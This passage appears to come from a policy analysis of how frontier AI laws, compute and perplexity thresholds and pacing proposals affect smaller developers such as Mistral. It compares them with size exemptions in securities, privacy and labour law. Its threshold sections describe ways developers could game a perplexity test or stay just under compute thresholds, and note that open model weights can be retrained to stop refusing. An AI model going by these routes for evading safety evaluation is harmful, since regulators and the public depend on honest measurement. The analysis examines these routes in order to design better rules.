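The claim about slowing the leaders is weaker. SB 53 requires disclosure, which causes little delay, and the leading laboratories already disclosed most of what it requires. The October draft does not require approval before release. Cimino said Amodei's newer ideas on pacing were too recent for Anthropic to have worked out whether or how to turn them into policy language. Before those ideas, Anthropic had mainly proposed rules that placed little burden on the leaders. The Framework's penalties are an exception because they depend on worldwide revenue. A 1% penalty, for example, would be $5 million for a company with $500 million in sales and $650 million for one with $65 billion.

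Under the theory of raising rivals' costs, the test is whether a law costs enough to change who enters or leaves the market. Here the evidence favours Amodei. A $1 million evaluation is 0.1% of a $1 billion research budget, and nobody would abandon a frontier laboratory over it. Sacks's argument about delay is stronger. In August, he warned that a regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval." A long queue could well drive out a company with one product and impatient investors, but it would come from a licensing system, which the October draft does not contain.

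The two sides of the exemption debate are describing different companies. Amodei is right that small firms are exempt, but a competitive frontier model costs billions of dollars, so any serious challenger will probably pass $1 billion in research spending before or soon after its first launch. The exemption therefore protects companies only until roughly the point where they become rivals. This makes it weaker evidence against regulatory capture, though it does not show that Anthropic chose the figure for this reason.

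The companies just above the threshold would have the same duties as Anthropic with a small fraction of its income. Amodei doesn't address them in his reply, and neither does Sacks, whose warning about all of Silicon Valley draws attention away from the few companies that would actually pay. A tier for companies with between, say, $500 million and $5 billion in AI revenue would help them more than a higher compute threshold, which they would soon cross anyway.

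Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, even though big chains probably comply more easily. The comparison is reassuring about most regulation but less so about frontier AI, which has only five or six laboratories. If one of them closes, the others may gain a good deal, as the Cournot example suggests, whereas one restaurant's closure hardly benefits the rest.

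### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to what Sacks fears. It would create a licensing system in which independent verification organisations assess advanced models and developers need approval before releasing them. The assessment is mostly a fixed cost per model. The wait for approval, like any delay, usually uses up a larger share of a follower's resources than a leader's.

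How long developers wait depends on the staff available and the number of models. In comments on an earlier blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a pre-release gate would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those by a new private industry.

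If a single review team needed three weeks for each model, it could review about 17 a year. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, so a threshold that rose with the largest model would produce little or no queue. Their middle forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP implies an average of about 38 new ones a year, more than twice what the team could review. A threshold that low would therefore delay the leaders' models too, unless the agency reviewed the most capable models first. In that case, the followers would wait longest, even though their models probably need review least.

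Requiring approval would add less to the leading developers' current costs than it seems. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A White House group, the SI Force, has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Mowshowitz argues that a formal procedure with a quick right of appeal would be much better than such improvised decisions. It might also help trailing developers, which are less likely than the leaders to have White House contacts.

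The SAFE AI Act draft goes further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment", and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed too dangerous. A leading laboratory therefore could not use a new model for its own research while waiting to sell it. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy sponsor the draft, and Maloy is its only Republican backer.

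If the government also paid the evaluators, a small laboratory wouldn't have to compete with large ones for auditors. It would still have to give the evaluators time and access, and working with them would occupy a larger share of a staff of 100 than of a staff of 5,000.

SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The cost of liability grows with use, unlike the cost of an audit, so the most popular models would produce the most claims. A leader could spread the risk over many customers or insure against it. A single large judgment could bankrupt a follower, although a company with few assets has less to lose than the harm it might cause. Liability could raise prices, because it adds to the cost of each extra unit of use. The leaders would gain from that only if the price rose by more than their own liability cost per unit.

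Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after enactment, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider 18 months a very long wait given the pace of AI. However, the delay would give a follower time to build a safety team.

### Limits on the pace of development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would burden the leading developers more clearly than anything in the October draft. It would provide for outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

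A laboratory that produced two such models a year would spend 120 to 180 days of that year waiting. Its researchers could keep working with the older model, so progress would slow rather than stop. The delay would still matter because AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

The wait shrinks or protects a lead depending on what "much stronger" refers to. For example, a leader might be 180 days ahead of a follower.

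- If only models well beyond the existing frontier trigger the wait, the leader waits 90 days and the follower doesn't. The lead falls to 90 days.
- If each company compares a new model with its own last one, the follower waits too when it takes the same step. The lead stays at 180 days.
- A newcomer has no earlier model, so under the second reading its first large model might always count as much stronger.

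The second reading could even favour the leader. A company that releases many models can split one large improvement into several that are each too small to trigger the wait, but a company trying to catch up needs large improvements.

Amodei's description of slowing leaders and helping smaller competitors fits the first reading well. A detailed proposal would also have to specify who may use the new model during the wait. If customers could use it for AI research while its developer could not, a rival could buy access and get ahead, so the leader would have a reason to delay the sale as well.

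SAFE raises the same problem in a stronger form. It would let CAISI require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Suppose CAISI let each developer increase its training compute fourfold a year. A follower at 10^25 operations would need about 3.3 years to reach 10^27, where Sacks puts the leaders today. If all developers grew at the limit, the leaders would still be a hundredfold ahead for as long as the rule lasted. A shared ceiling would let followers catch up, because they could keep growing until they reached it.

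The draft authorizes CAISI to set such limits but does not set them itself, and CAISI could apply them only to the leading companies. A company that wanted to protect its lead would support equal growth rates for everyone, which could sound fair.

### Perplexity as a threshold

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to keep people in control of AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) describes the proposal as a series of agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

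Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N))

If a model gave the right token a probability of one tenth every time, its perplexity would be 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If it gave the right token a probability of 1/2 in one case and 1/8 in another, its perplexity over the two would be 4. A lower score is better, so a legal threshold would cover models below a set value. Everyone would have to use the same text and divide it into tokens the same way, or the scores would not be comparable.

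As a threshold, perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it measures a result instead of an input. An efficient developer that trained an excellent model with 9 × 10^24 operations would escape a compute threshold of 10^25 but not a well-chosen perplexity threshold. The compute threshold would instead cover a less efficient company, probably a follower, that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train an ordinary model, while the perplexity threshold would not. Measuring perplexity also takes little compute, because the developer only has to run the model over a text once.

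Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's perplexity figures and offering to work with others on the measure. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could game it easily, and that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

There are strong objections to using perplexity alone. A model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to finish tasks such as fixing a program. The second stage can make the model far more useful without making it better at predicting text. A laboratory close to the limit could therefore stop improving how well its model predicts text and spend its money on reinforcement learning instead.

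A perplexity test can be very easy to game. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 80% and a wrong one 20%. If the developer changes these probabilities to 60% and 40%, the model still ranks the right word first, but its perplexity on that choice rises from 1.25 to 1.67. An inspector with access to the model could detect this change. A developer could also train the model without the kinds of text used in the test, which would be harder to prove.

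A perplexity limit would first bind the laboratories with the best text predictors, which are probably the leaders. Followers could catch up while the leaders prepared their safeguards. The limit would therefore be better for followers than a cap on growth rates, as long as the cost of proving safety doesn't become a new barrier when they reach the limit themselves. It could miss a company that greatly improves a modest base model through reinforcement learning.

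Open models create the opposite problem, because once anyone can download a base model that exceeds the limit, every start-up that adapts it also has a model over the limit, regardless of what it spent. Without a size test or an exemption for companies that adapt existing models, the limit could cover more Silicon Valley companies than the compute threshold Sacks objects to.

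## Companies near the lines

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the best real example of a developer close to a compute threshold. It trains large models from scratch and sells them in the EU, where the threshold is lowest, but it has far less money than the leading American labs. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $65 billion in a single round that May. The Financial Times put Mistral's annualised revenue at more than $400 million in February 2026.

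### Which Mistral models exceed 10^25?

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations includes two Mistral models from 2024, Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2. Epoch based its estimate for Mistral Large on the known cost of training and a cloud company's prices. For Large 2, it also used information about the training cluster and test scores. Both estimates are rough. Estimates from test scores alone are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an overestimate of that size would put Large 2 below the threshold.

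*Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4, its current flagship, for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Mistral says it used 3,800. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision most developers use, so 3,800 of them running at full speed for 60 days would perform 4.9 × 10^25 operations. Large training runs often reach 30% to 40% of full speed, which would bring the total to between 1.5 and 2 × 10^25. Large 4 would be below the threshold only if the chips averaged less than about 20% of full speed.

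| Model | Release | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Large | February 2024 | About 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | About 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Unclear, possibly below 10^25 |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | Probably 1.5 to 2 × 10^25 |

It is harder to tell whether Large 3 reached 10^25 operations, because the length of its training run isn't public. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which would take about three and a half months to reach 10^25 at 35% of full speed. The model has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each token (Mistral, 2025). The Commission's formula counts only these active parameters, so Large 3 would reach 10^25 after about 41 trillion tokens. If all its parameters were active, it would reach 10^25 after about 2.5 trillion.

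In its legal documents, Mistral labels Large 3 and three versions of its Medium model "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. This suggests the company considers them lower-tier models, but it doesn't settle the question, because every model with systemic risk is also a general-purpose model.

If the estimate for Large 4 is right, Mistral has the upper-tier duties now. Large 4 came out after the Commission's enforcement powers began, so it gets none of the extra time the Act allows for older models. Mistral could argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but that would be difficult because it advertises Large 4 as one of the world's top five models on an index of cybersecurity skill. On one test in that index, Large 4 has the highest score of any model, partly because several leading closed models refuse to do the task.

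### What Mistral has said and done

In July 2025, Mistral joined dozens of European companies in asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. It signed the Code of Practice the same month, according to *Mistral AI*, a directory entry from Europe Alternatives. These decisions are compatible, since a company can think a law is badly timed and still prefer the clearest way to comply with it.

In September 2026, Mistral accused some in the industry of using calls for regulation to strengthen their market position (Boursorama, *Appels à réguler l'IA*, 2026). Two weeks later its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026). This is close to Sacks's charge, and it comes from a company that really is trying to catch up. But Mistral was reacting to calls for a slowdown,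 which would threaten a follower much more than the evaluations and paperwork it already has to do.

Mistral's safety work on Large 4 shows what compliance can look like for a smaller developer. The company opened a public preview of the model on 6 October and planned to publish its parameters three weeks later. During those weeks, cybersecurity companies, other vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with fewer restrictions. Mistral then reported that the final model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, up from about 95% for the preview.

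The three-week wait probably did Mistral little harm. Customers could already use the preview, and Mistral used the time for more reinforcement learning, which raised the model's score on one coding test from 28% to 41%. The effect on safety was mixed, because the released model was more capable than the one Mistral's partners had started testing. A refusal rate is also weak evidence that an open model is safe, because anyone who downloads the parameters can train the model to stop refusing.

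Publishing a model's parameters saves Mistral money on security, because it has to protect the model only until release. A follower that sells access to a closed model has to keep paying to protect it.

Mistral has done less on documentation. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company zero for explaining how it acquires training data. The EU requires a public summary of that data even for lower-tier models, and AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* gives one of Mistral's summaries a C, or about 58%. The summary omits the websites that Mistral crawled and some of the large public datasets it used. AIAL also found it largely identical to the summaries for related models. This reuse is poor transparency, but it also means that a second or third summary costs almost nothing to write.

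### Laboratories with billions and few sales

Mistral has customers, but Safe Superintelligence had no product and about 20 employees when it raised $2 billion in April 2025, bringing its total to $3 billion. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024. Reflection AI, which plans to release open models, had about 60 employees when it raised $2 billion in October 2025. Safe Superintelligence and Reflection may have grown a good deal since.

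Neither has published its training compute, but both can afford to pass every threshold. At the A100 prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $178 million, so a company that spent $2 billion on nothing else could pay for eleven such runs. How the law treats these laboratories therefore depends on what a threshold measures. The table applies three tests from earlier laws and bills, along with a test of research spending.

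| Test | Mistral | Reflection AI | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: above 10^25 FLOP | Probably full duties | Full duties if it releases a model that large in the EU | None while it releases nothing |
| SB 1047: above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing | None | Full duties if it trains a model that large | Full duties if it trains a model that large |
| SB 53: above 10^26 FLOP, then $500 million in revenue | None | Lighter duties if it trains a model that large | Lighter duties if it trains a model that large |
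| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Possibly covered | Probably none | Probably none |

Mistral has duties only under the test with the lowest compute threshold, 10^25. Training Large 4 took about 5.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $27 million even at $5 an hour, far below the threshold of a $100 million cost test. Anthropic's June Framework also sets its compute threshold at 10^25, so it might cover Mistral once the company has more than $500 million in AI revenue, which may not be far off.

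Safe Superintelligence could train an extremely capable model and have no EU duties, since the Act covers models that reach the EU market. In California, it would become a frontier developer as soon as it began a large enough training run. But SB 53 requires a model report only on release, so until then the company's main duties would be to report serious incidents and protect safety staff who raise concerns. This leaves a gap if the danger comes from what a laboratory does with a model internally.

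### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, suggests regulating the company as a whole, much as governments supervise banks and insurers. The law would cover companies that meet a test such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many risks depend on how a company behaves across all its work, including how it guards its models and uses them internally. A single model's training compute is a poor guide to that behavior, and it becomes a worse one as developers find other ways to improve models.

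A spending test would cover a secretive laboratory that a revenue test misses, if the laboratory spends enough. Safe Superintelligence and Reflection probably didn't spend enough in 2025. At $1 billion a year, Safe Superintelligence would have run through all its funding in three years, and Reflection in two. A company that has raised $2 billion may spend only $600 million a year. The test would exempt both companies until they had raised much more, and by then they could also afford a safety team.

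Whether a law covers Mistral could depend on accounting. The company borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 Nvidia chips near Paris, according to IntuitionLabs. If it also spends $300 million a year on research, counting the whole purchase as research spending in the year it is made would bring the total to $1.13 billion, and Mistral would be covered. Spreading the cost over five years would bring the total to $466 million, and it would be exempt. Some of the chips will also serve customers, and that share of the cost shouldn't count as research. A law would have to specify how to count these costs and whether to include free computing from an investor.

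The test could cover a maker of self-driving cars that spends billions on AI but trains no general-purpose model, and it would miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic's Framework avoids covering the car maker by also requiring 10^25 operations, but this brings back the problems of measuring compute, which Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

### How a company can avoid a threshold

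Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, study what they call "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They identify three kinds under the AI Act: staying outside the Act's scope, using one of its exemptions, and moving into a category with lighter duties. They include only lawful conduct that would save the company money.

The motive cited for weakening a product to avoid the rules is the cost of compliance, based on the €400,000 and 17% estimates for high-risk systems. A frontier developer would save a much smaller share of its budget by avoiding the rules, so it has less reason to weaken a product.

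#### Train below the threshold

The simplest way to stay under a compute threshold is to stop a training run early and improve the model in ways that don't count toward the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much compute several techniques can save.

- Reusing an existing model to teach a new one can reduce training compute by up to about ten times.
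- Expanding a trained model, instead of training a bigger one from scratch, saves 20% to 76%.
- Using 100 to 1,000 times more computing for each answer can replace about a hundredfold of training compute.

The last technique replaces a fixed cost with one that grows with sales. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year, and avoiding it adds one cent to the cost of each answer. Avoiding it saves money only if the company gives fewer than 200 million answers a year. A popular chatbot gives more than that in a day, so the technique suits a company with few customers.

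Fine-tuning was another possible gap. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. They chose that figure because fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by about 2%, a statistically significant amount, once it uses 14.4% of that compute.

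If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 1.2 × 10^25, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26. Under the proposal, the fine-tuning would not count because it is only 13% of the original compute. If the developer instead fine-tuned with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, or 17% of the original, all of it would count and the model would be covered.

The evidence for the 15% figure is weak. Pistillo and Villalobos say that their estimates of compute savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them. The fine-tuned models in their charts date from 2022, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. A 2% average gain is also a poor indicator of whether a model has learned something dangerous.

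President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and SB 53 and the EU's rules count all of a developer's own fine-tuning, so the gap has mostly closed for original developers. A percentage still matters for companies that modify other people's models, and the EU sets it at one third. If the EU used 15%, a start-up adapting a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would become its provider, with all the upper-tier duties, after 9 × 10^24 operations instead of 2 × 10^25. A rule meant to stop large developers from avoiding the law would then mostly affect small companies.

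Counting the compute saved by reusing existing models would have a similar effect. At the full tenfold adjustment, a start-up that used 1.1 × 10^24 operations to train a model with help from an existing one would count as having used 1.1 × 10^25. The adjusted figure is a fairer measure of what the model can do, but using it would put companies with very small budgets over the threshold.

#### Build on someone else's model

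A company can skip the large training run and adapt an open model instead. The first product from Thinking Machines, another laboratory that raised $2 billion in 2025, was Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune other developers' open models. Adapting an open model is cheap and carries few legal duties, but the product starts out no better than the model it is built on.

That can leave a company well behind. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test by the British and American governments of how well Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, could carry out a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. But the gap is narrowing, and many customers don't need the best model.

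#### Stay out, restructure or sell

A developer could keep a model out of the EU or use it only internally. Yew and colleagues also point to the Act's exemption for models that serve only scientific research. A laboratory that has no product yet would lose little by taking these options. A company like Mistral, whose main selling point is that it is European, can't give up the European market.

Restructuring is of limited use for staying below the thresholds. The EU's threshold doesn't depend on revenue, so moving sales to another company has no effect on it, and SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue in the total. Under a spending test, a laboratory might ask a cloud company to buy the chips in return for a share of later profits. A regulator could prevent this by valuing computing at market prices regardless of who pays, as SB 1047 did.

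Selling to a larger company could reduce a laboratory's compliance costs. The buyer's revenue would put the laboratory in California's top tier at once, but the buyer probably already has a safety team and a framework. If compliance costs the laboratory $3 million a year on its own and $0.5 million inside a larger company, the sale saves $2.5 million a year. That is too little to determine whether a laboratory worth billions should be sold. A long wait for approval could be a better reason to sell, because the buyer has income from other products during the wait.

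### Is anyone doing this?

There is no good evidence yet that companies keep models just below a threshold. In 2025, Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoidance under the AI Act, so they had to rely mostly on examples from other fields. In one, seed producers responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to cause mutations, which produced similar crops that the rules didn't cover.

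Epoch's compute estimates are too rough to show whether models cluster just below the 10^25 threshold. Some models are known to be just below it, such as Meta's video generator Movie Gen. But Movie Gen came out in 2024, before the duties began, and its training compute could have landed there by chance.

Mistral's flagship models have stayed close to 10^25 for more than two years, while the industry's largest training runs grew about tenfold. Mistral's chip supply is enough to explain this, since a company with 3,000 or 4,000 chips can't go much higher in a few months. If Large 4 is above the threshold, that is also evidence that Mistral wasn't deliberately staying below it, because a somewhat shorter run would have kept the model under.

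Some companies have withheld products, but apparently not because of the thresholds. Meta kept some Llama models out of the EU in 2024, and Apple delayed several features there. Meta's dispute was mainly about data protection and Apple's about competition law, and neither company is small. Constantin reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model didn't meet the company's safety standards. Other companies may have changed their plans without saying so, since a start-up that decides against a large training run has no reason to announce it. The US state laws are too new, and their thresholds too high, to have affected many companies.

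Inflection's history suggests that companies behind the frontier have bigger problems than compliance costs. Inflection trained two models with almost exactly 10^25 operations, the first before EU negotiators had agreed on that threshold. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff. The AI Act wasn't yet in force, so the cost of complying with it can hardly have been the reason.

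### Chips, data and staff

Compliance costs little compared with chips. Mistral is paying $830 million for 13,800 chips, or about $60,000 for each one installed. The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs for a model at 10^25 operations, plus a $1 million audit, comes to roughly $2 million, the price of 35 chips. Even a $10 million compliance programme would cost only about 1.2% as much as the chip order.

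The cost of chips also grows much faster. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training at the leading edge multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. A company that spends $50 million on a run this year would need $100 million to $175 million next year to keep its relative position. The increase alone is at least 25 times the $2 million for compliance. A company's location also matters, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier models. Mensch told CNBC that Mistral was raising capital for the computing power to train bigger and more powerful models.

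Regulation can even help a company behind the frontier, such as Mistral. When the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. Mistral sells protection against this risk by letting customers run Large 4 on their own computers, where no government can switch it off from abroad.

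The cost of disclosing training data is harder to estimate. Mistral tells customers that it keeps its training datasets proprietary, which suggests it sees them as a competitive advantage. The summary the EU requires takes time to write, and a detailed list of sources could also help rivals copy the data mix and help copyright owners find grounds to sue. Leading companies face the same risks and may have more to lose.

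Staffing comes closest to making compliance a serious obstacle. The five extra employees that The Future Society counted for evaluations would be a negligible addition for a company of 5,000 people, and Reflection, with 60, could manage. Safe Superintelligence would have had to assign a quarter of its 20 employees or hire five more. People who can judge whether a model is dangerous are often those every laboratory wants for research.

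Companies behind the frontier already struggle to keep AI specialists. In 2025 Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and after Sutskever refused, it hired the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross. Mistral's *European AI*, a set of policy proposals, asks governments to make it easier for AI specialists to move to Europe and to simplify the paperwork. Those changes could help Mistral more than a higher compute threshold, which would save it perhaps $2 million a model but wouldn't help it recruit researchers.

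## What size exemptions did in other regulated fields

Frontier AI laws are too recent to show how their thresholds affect smaller developers, but economists have long studied size limits in other fields. The closest parallels are a US audit rule, French labour law and US regulation in general. EU privacy law gives small firms little relief, so it shows what can happen when nearly every firm has to comply.

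### The American audit rule

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 requires the managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud in the accounts. An outside auditor must then attest to the quality of those controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed both requirements for companies with a public float (the market value of shares not owned by insiders) below $75 million. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted these companies from the audit requirement.

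For several years, very similar companies on either side of $75 million therefore had different duties. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this difference to measure the rule's cost. The method, regression discontinuity, compares companies just above a threshold with those just below it, assuming that they are otherwise alike. Some of the 301 companies in the sample might have reduced their float in 2004 to escape the rule. Iliev therefore predicted each company's 2004 float from its 2002 float, which it could not have manipulated for that purpose, as Dharmapala (2023) explains in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*.

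Iliev found that compliance raised audit fees by 86%, according to *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014). For the average company, the increase was about $528,000, or 0.4% of its market value of about $135 million. Iliev also found that companies reported their earnings more cautiously, but on balance compliance lowered the market value of small firms.

Researchers disagree about whether the cost stayed that high. Coates and Srinivasan think early figures overstate it, because companies and auditors were still learning and regulators simplified the rule in 2007. The thousand largest American companies spent an average of $5.9 million in the first year, and surveys found that costs fell by 15% to 40% by the second. But McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, writing on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, find that the burden on small companies lasted. They studied companies with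 a float of $25 million to $125 million from 2004 to 2015, and estimate that compliance raised audit fees by 50% and overheads by 25%. Both increases shrank in 2009 and 2010, then returned to about their early levels once regulators began checking auditors' work more strictly.

### Staying below $75 million

The exemption gave some companies a reason to stay small, as Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) show in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*. In a 2008 draft, they compared exempt companies with covered ones worth up to $150 million, before and after the Act, using 6,946 firm-years (each is one company observed for one year). The covered companies had little reason to shrink, because until December 2005 a company that had crossed the threshold could become exempt only if its revenue and float stayed below $25 million for two years.

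After the Act, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to have a float below $75 million a year later. Those with a float of at least $45 million, which were most at risk of crossing that threshold, cut investment by 3.3% of their total assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They also paid out cash to shareholders more often and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4%.

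Other companies seem to have briefly pushed down their share price. The SEC's test used the float on a single day at the end of the second fiscal quarter. In a small sample of press releases, the share of exempt companies' news that was bad rose by 29 percentage points in that quarter, relative to the comparison group. The choice of measure also affected financing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) explains that a limit on the value of shares makes borrowing more attractive than issuing stock.

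Only a modest number of companies did any of this. Dharmapala collected the floats that companies reported from 1993 to 2015, counted the companies in each $1 million band, and fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold. The curve predicts 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million after the Act, and the actual count was 151 higher, an excess of about 13%. Nearly all of the excess dates from 2003 to 2009. It almost disappeared when the exemption became permanent, although staying below the threshold should then have been worth more. Dharmapala takes this as a reason to doubt that the burden was large, but adds that companies may also have found it costly to hold their float down.

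*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) uses the same kind of evidence and estimates a much higher cost. It examines three rules with size limits. Each rule cost companies near its limit 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value, according to Columbia Business School. Yet the paper finds that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed American companies. Coates and Srinivasan cite similar evidence that small companies were already going public less often before the Act, and that the permanent exemption did not reverse the trend.

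The effect on investment is also uncertain. Coates and Srinivasan describe a study by Albuquerque and Zhu, who found that investment fell about equally among companies above and below the $75 million line, and that the decline began in 1999 or earlier. Comparing the two groups could miss part of the effect, because exempt companies may have invested less to stay exempt. Still, the early start suggests that most of the decline had other causes.

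Frontier developers have less to gain from staying below a threshold than small listed companies do. If compliance costs Mistral about $2 million per model, that is roughly 0.01% of its valuation, about a fortieth of the burden Iliev measured. Staying below is also harder for them, because an AI developer that triples its sales every year passes a revenue threshold within months, while a listed company with a float of $70 million may remain near that size for years. California checks revenue again each year, so a developer whose sales fall back below the threshold returns to the lighter duties.

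The early shortage of auditors is a better guide to what may happen in AI. Gao and colleagues note that small companies had to compete with large ones for auditors who knew the new rule, and that their fees rose sharply. The same could happen in Illinois in 2028, with far fewer qualified auditors available.

Companies may also react to a rule that never applies to them. Most of the companies that went private soon after the Act were so small that they would never have had to comply with Section 404, and Coates and Srinivasan suggest that some may have misjudged how the law would develop. Sacks's warning that AI rules will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley could discourage investors in the same way, even if it proves wrong.

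### European privacy law

The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. The law raised the cost and legal risk of handling personal data, which affected the many vendors that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and other services.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to drop smaller vendors, and vendor concentration rose by 17%.

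Concentration can rise even when large vendors lose customers. Suppose 80 websites use a large vendor and 20 use a small one. If the large vendor keeps 76 and the small one keeps 9, total use falls by 15%. The large vendor has lost four customers, but its share has risen from 80% to 89%. The usual index of concentration, which adds up the squares of the market shares, rises by 19%, from 0.68 to 0.81.

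Compliance cost is only one possible cause of market concentration. Johnson and Shriver's *Data minimization & concentration* distinguishes it from two others. People may consent more readily to a company they recognise, and websites may choose large vendors because they expect better products or better compliance. AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* stresses the "skittishness" of publishers.

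The timing is more consistent with caution among websites than with vendors' compliance costs. Those costs would probably have driven small vendors out gradually, as they ran short of money, but websites dropped them within a week of the deadline. The overall effect also faded by the end of 2018, although the vendors still had to comply. It lasted longer among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The two causes overlap, however, since a website may avoid a small vendor because it doubts that the vendor can afford to comply. The study therefore shows that a privacy law can temporarily move business towards large firms, but it is weak evidence that fixed compliance costs caused the shift.

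An AI start-up that does only what California's lighter tier requires could also lose sales if cautious large customers want safety documents even from exempt developers.

The effect would probably be weaker than it was for website vendors. A website can remove one of many trackers in an afternoon, whereas a company that has built a product on one model has to test and adapt the product before switching. Frontier AI laws also put most of their duties on the developer, so choosing a small developer is less risky for a customer than choosing a small vendor was for a website.

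### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these laws cost.

Garicano and colleagues build on a 1978 theory by the economist Robert Lucas, in which managers differ in ability and the better ones run larger firms. Without the labour laws, the number of firms would fall smoothly as size increases. With them, some firms that would have grown a little past 50 employees stop at 49, which leaves a cluster below the threshold and a gap above it. Firms that would have been much larger comply but hire fewer people than they otherwise would. Garicano and colleagues work back from these distortions to the cost that would produce them, which they estimate is equivalent to a 2.3%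 tax on labour.

If everyone earns the same wage, a firm that grows from 49 to 50 employees starts paying a 2.3% tax on all 50 salaries, or 1.15 salaries in total. The fiftieth employee therefore costs more than twice as much as the forty-ninth.

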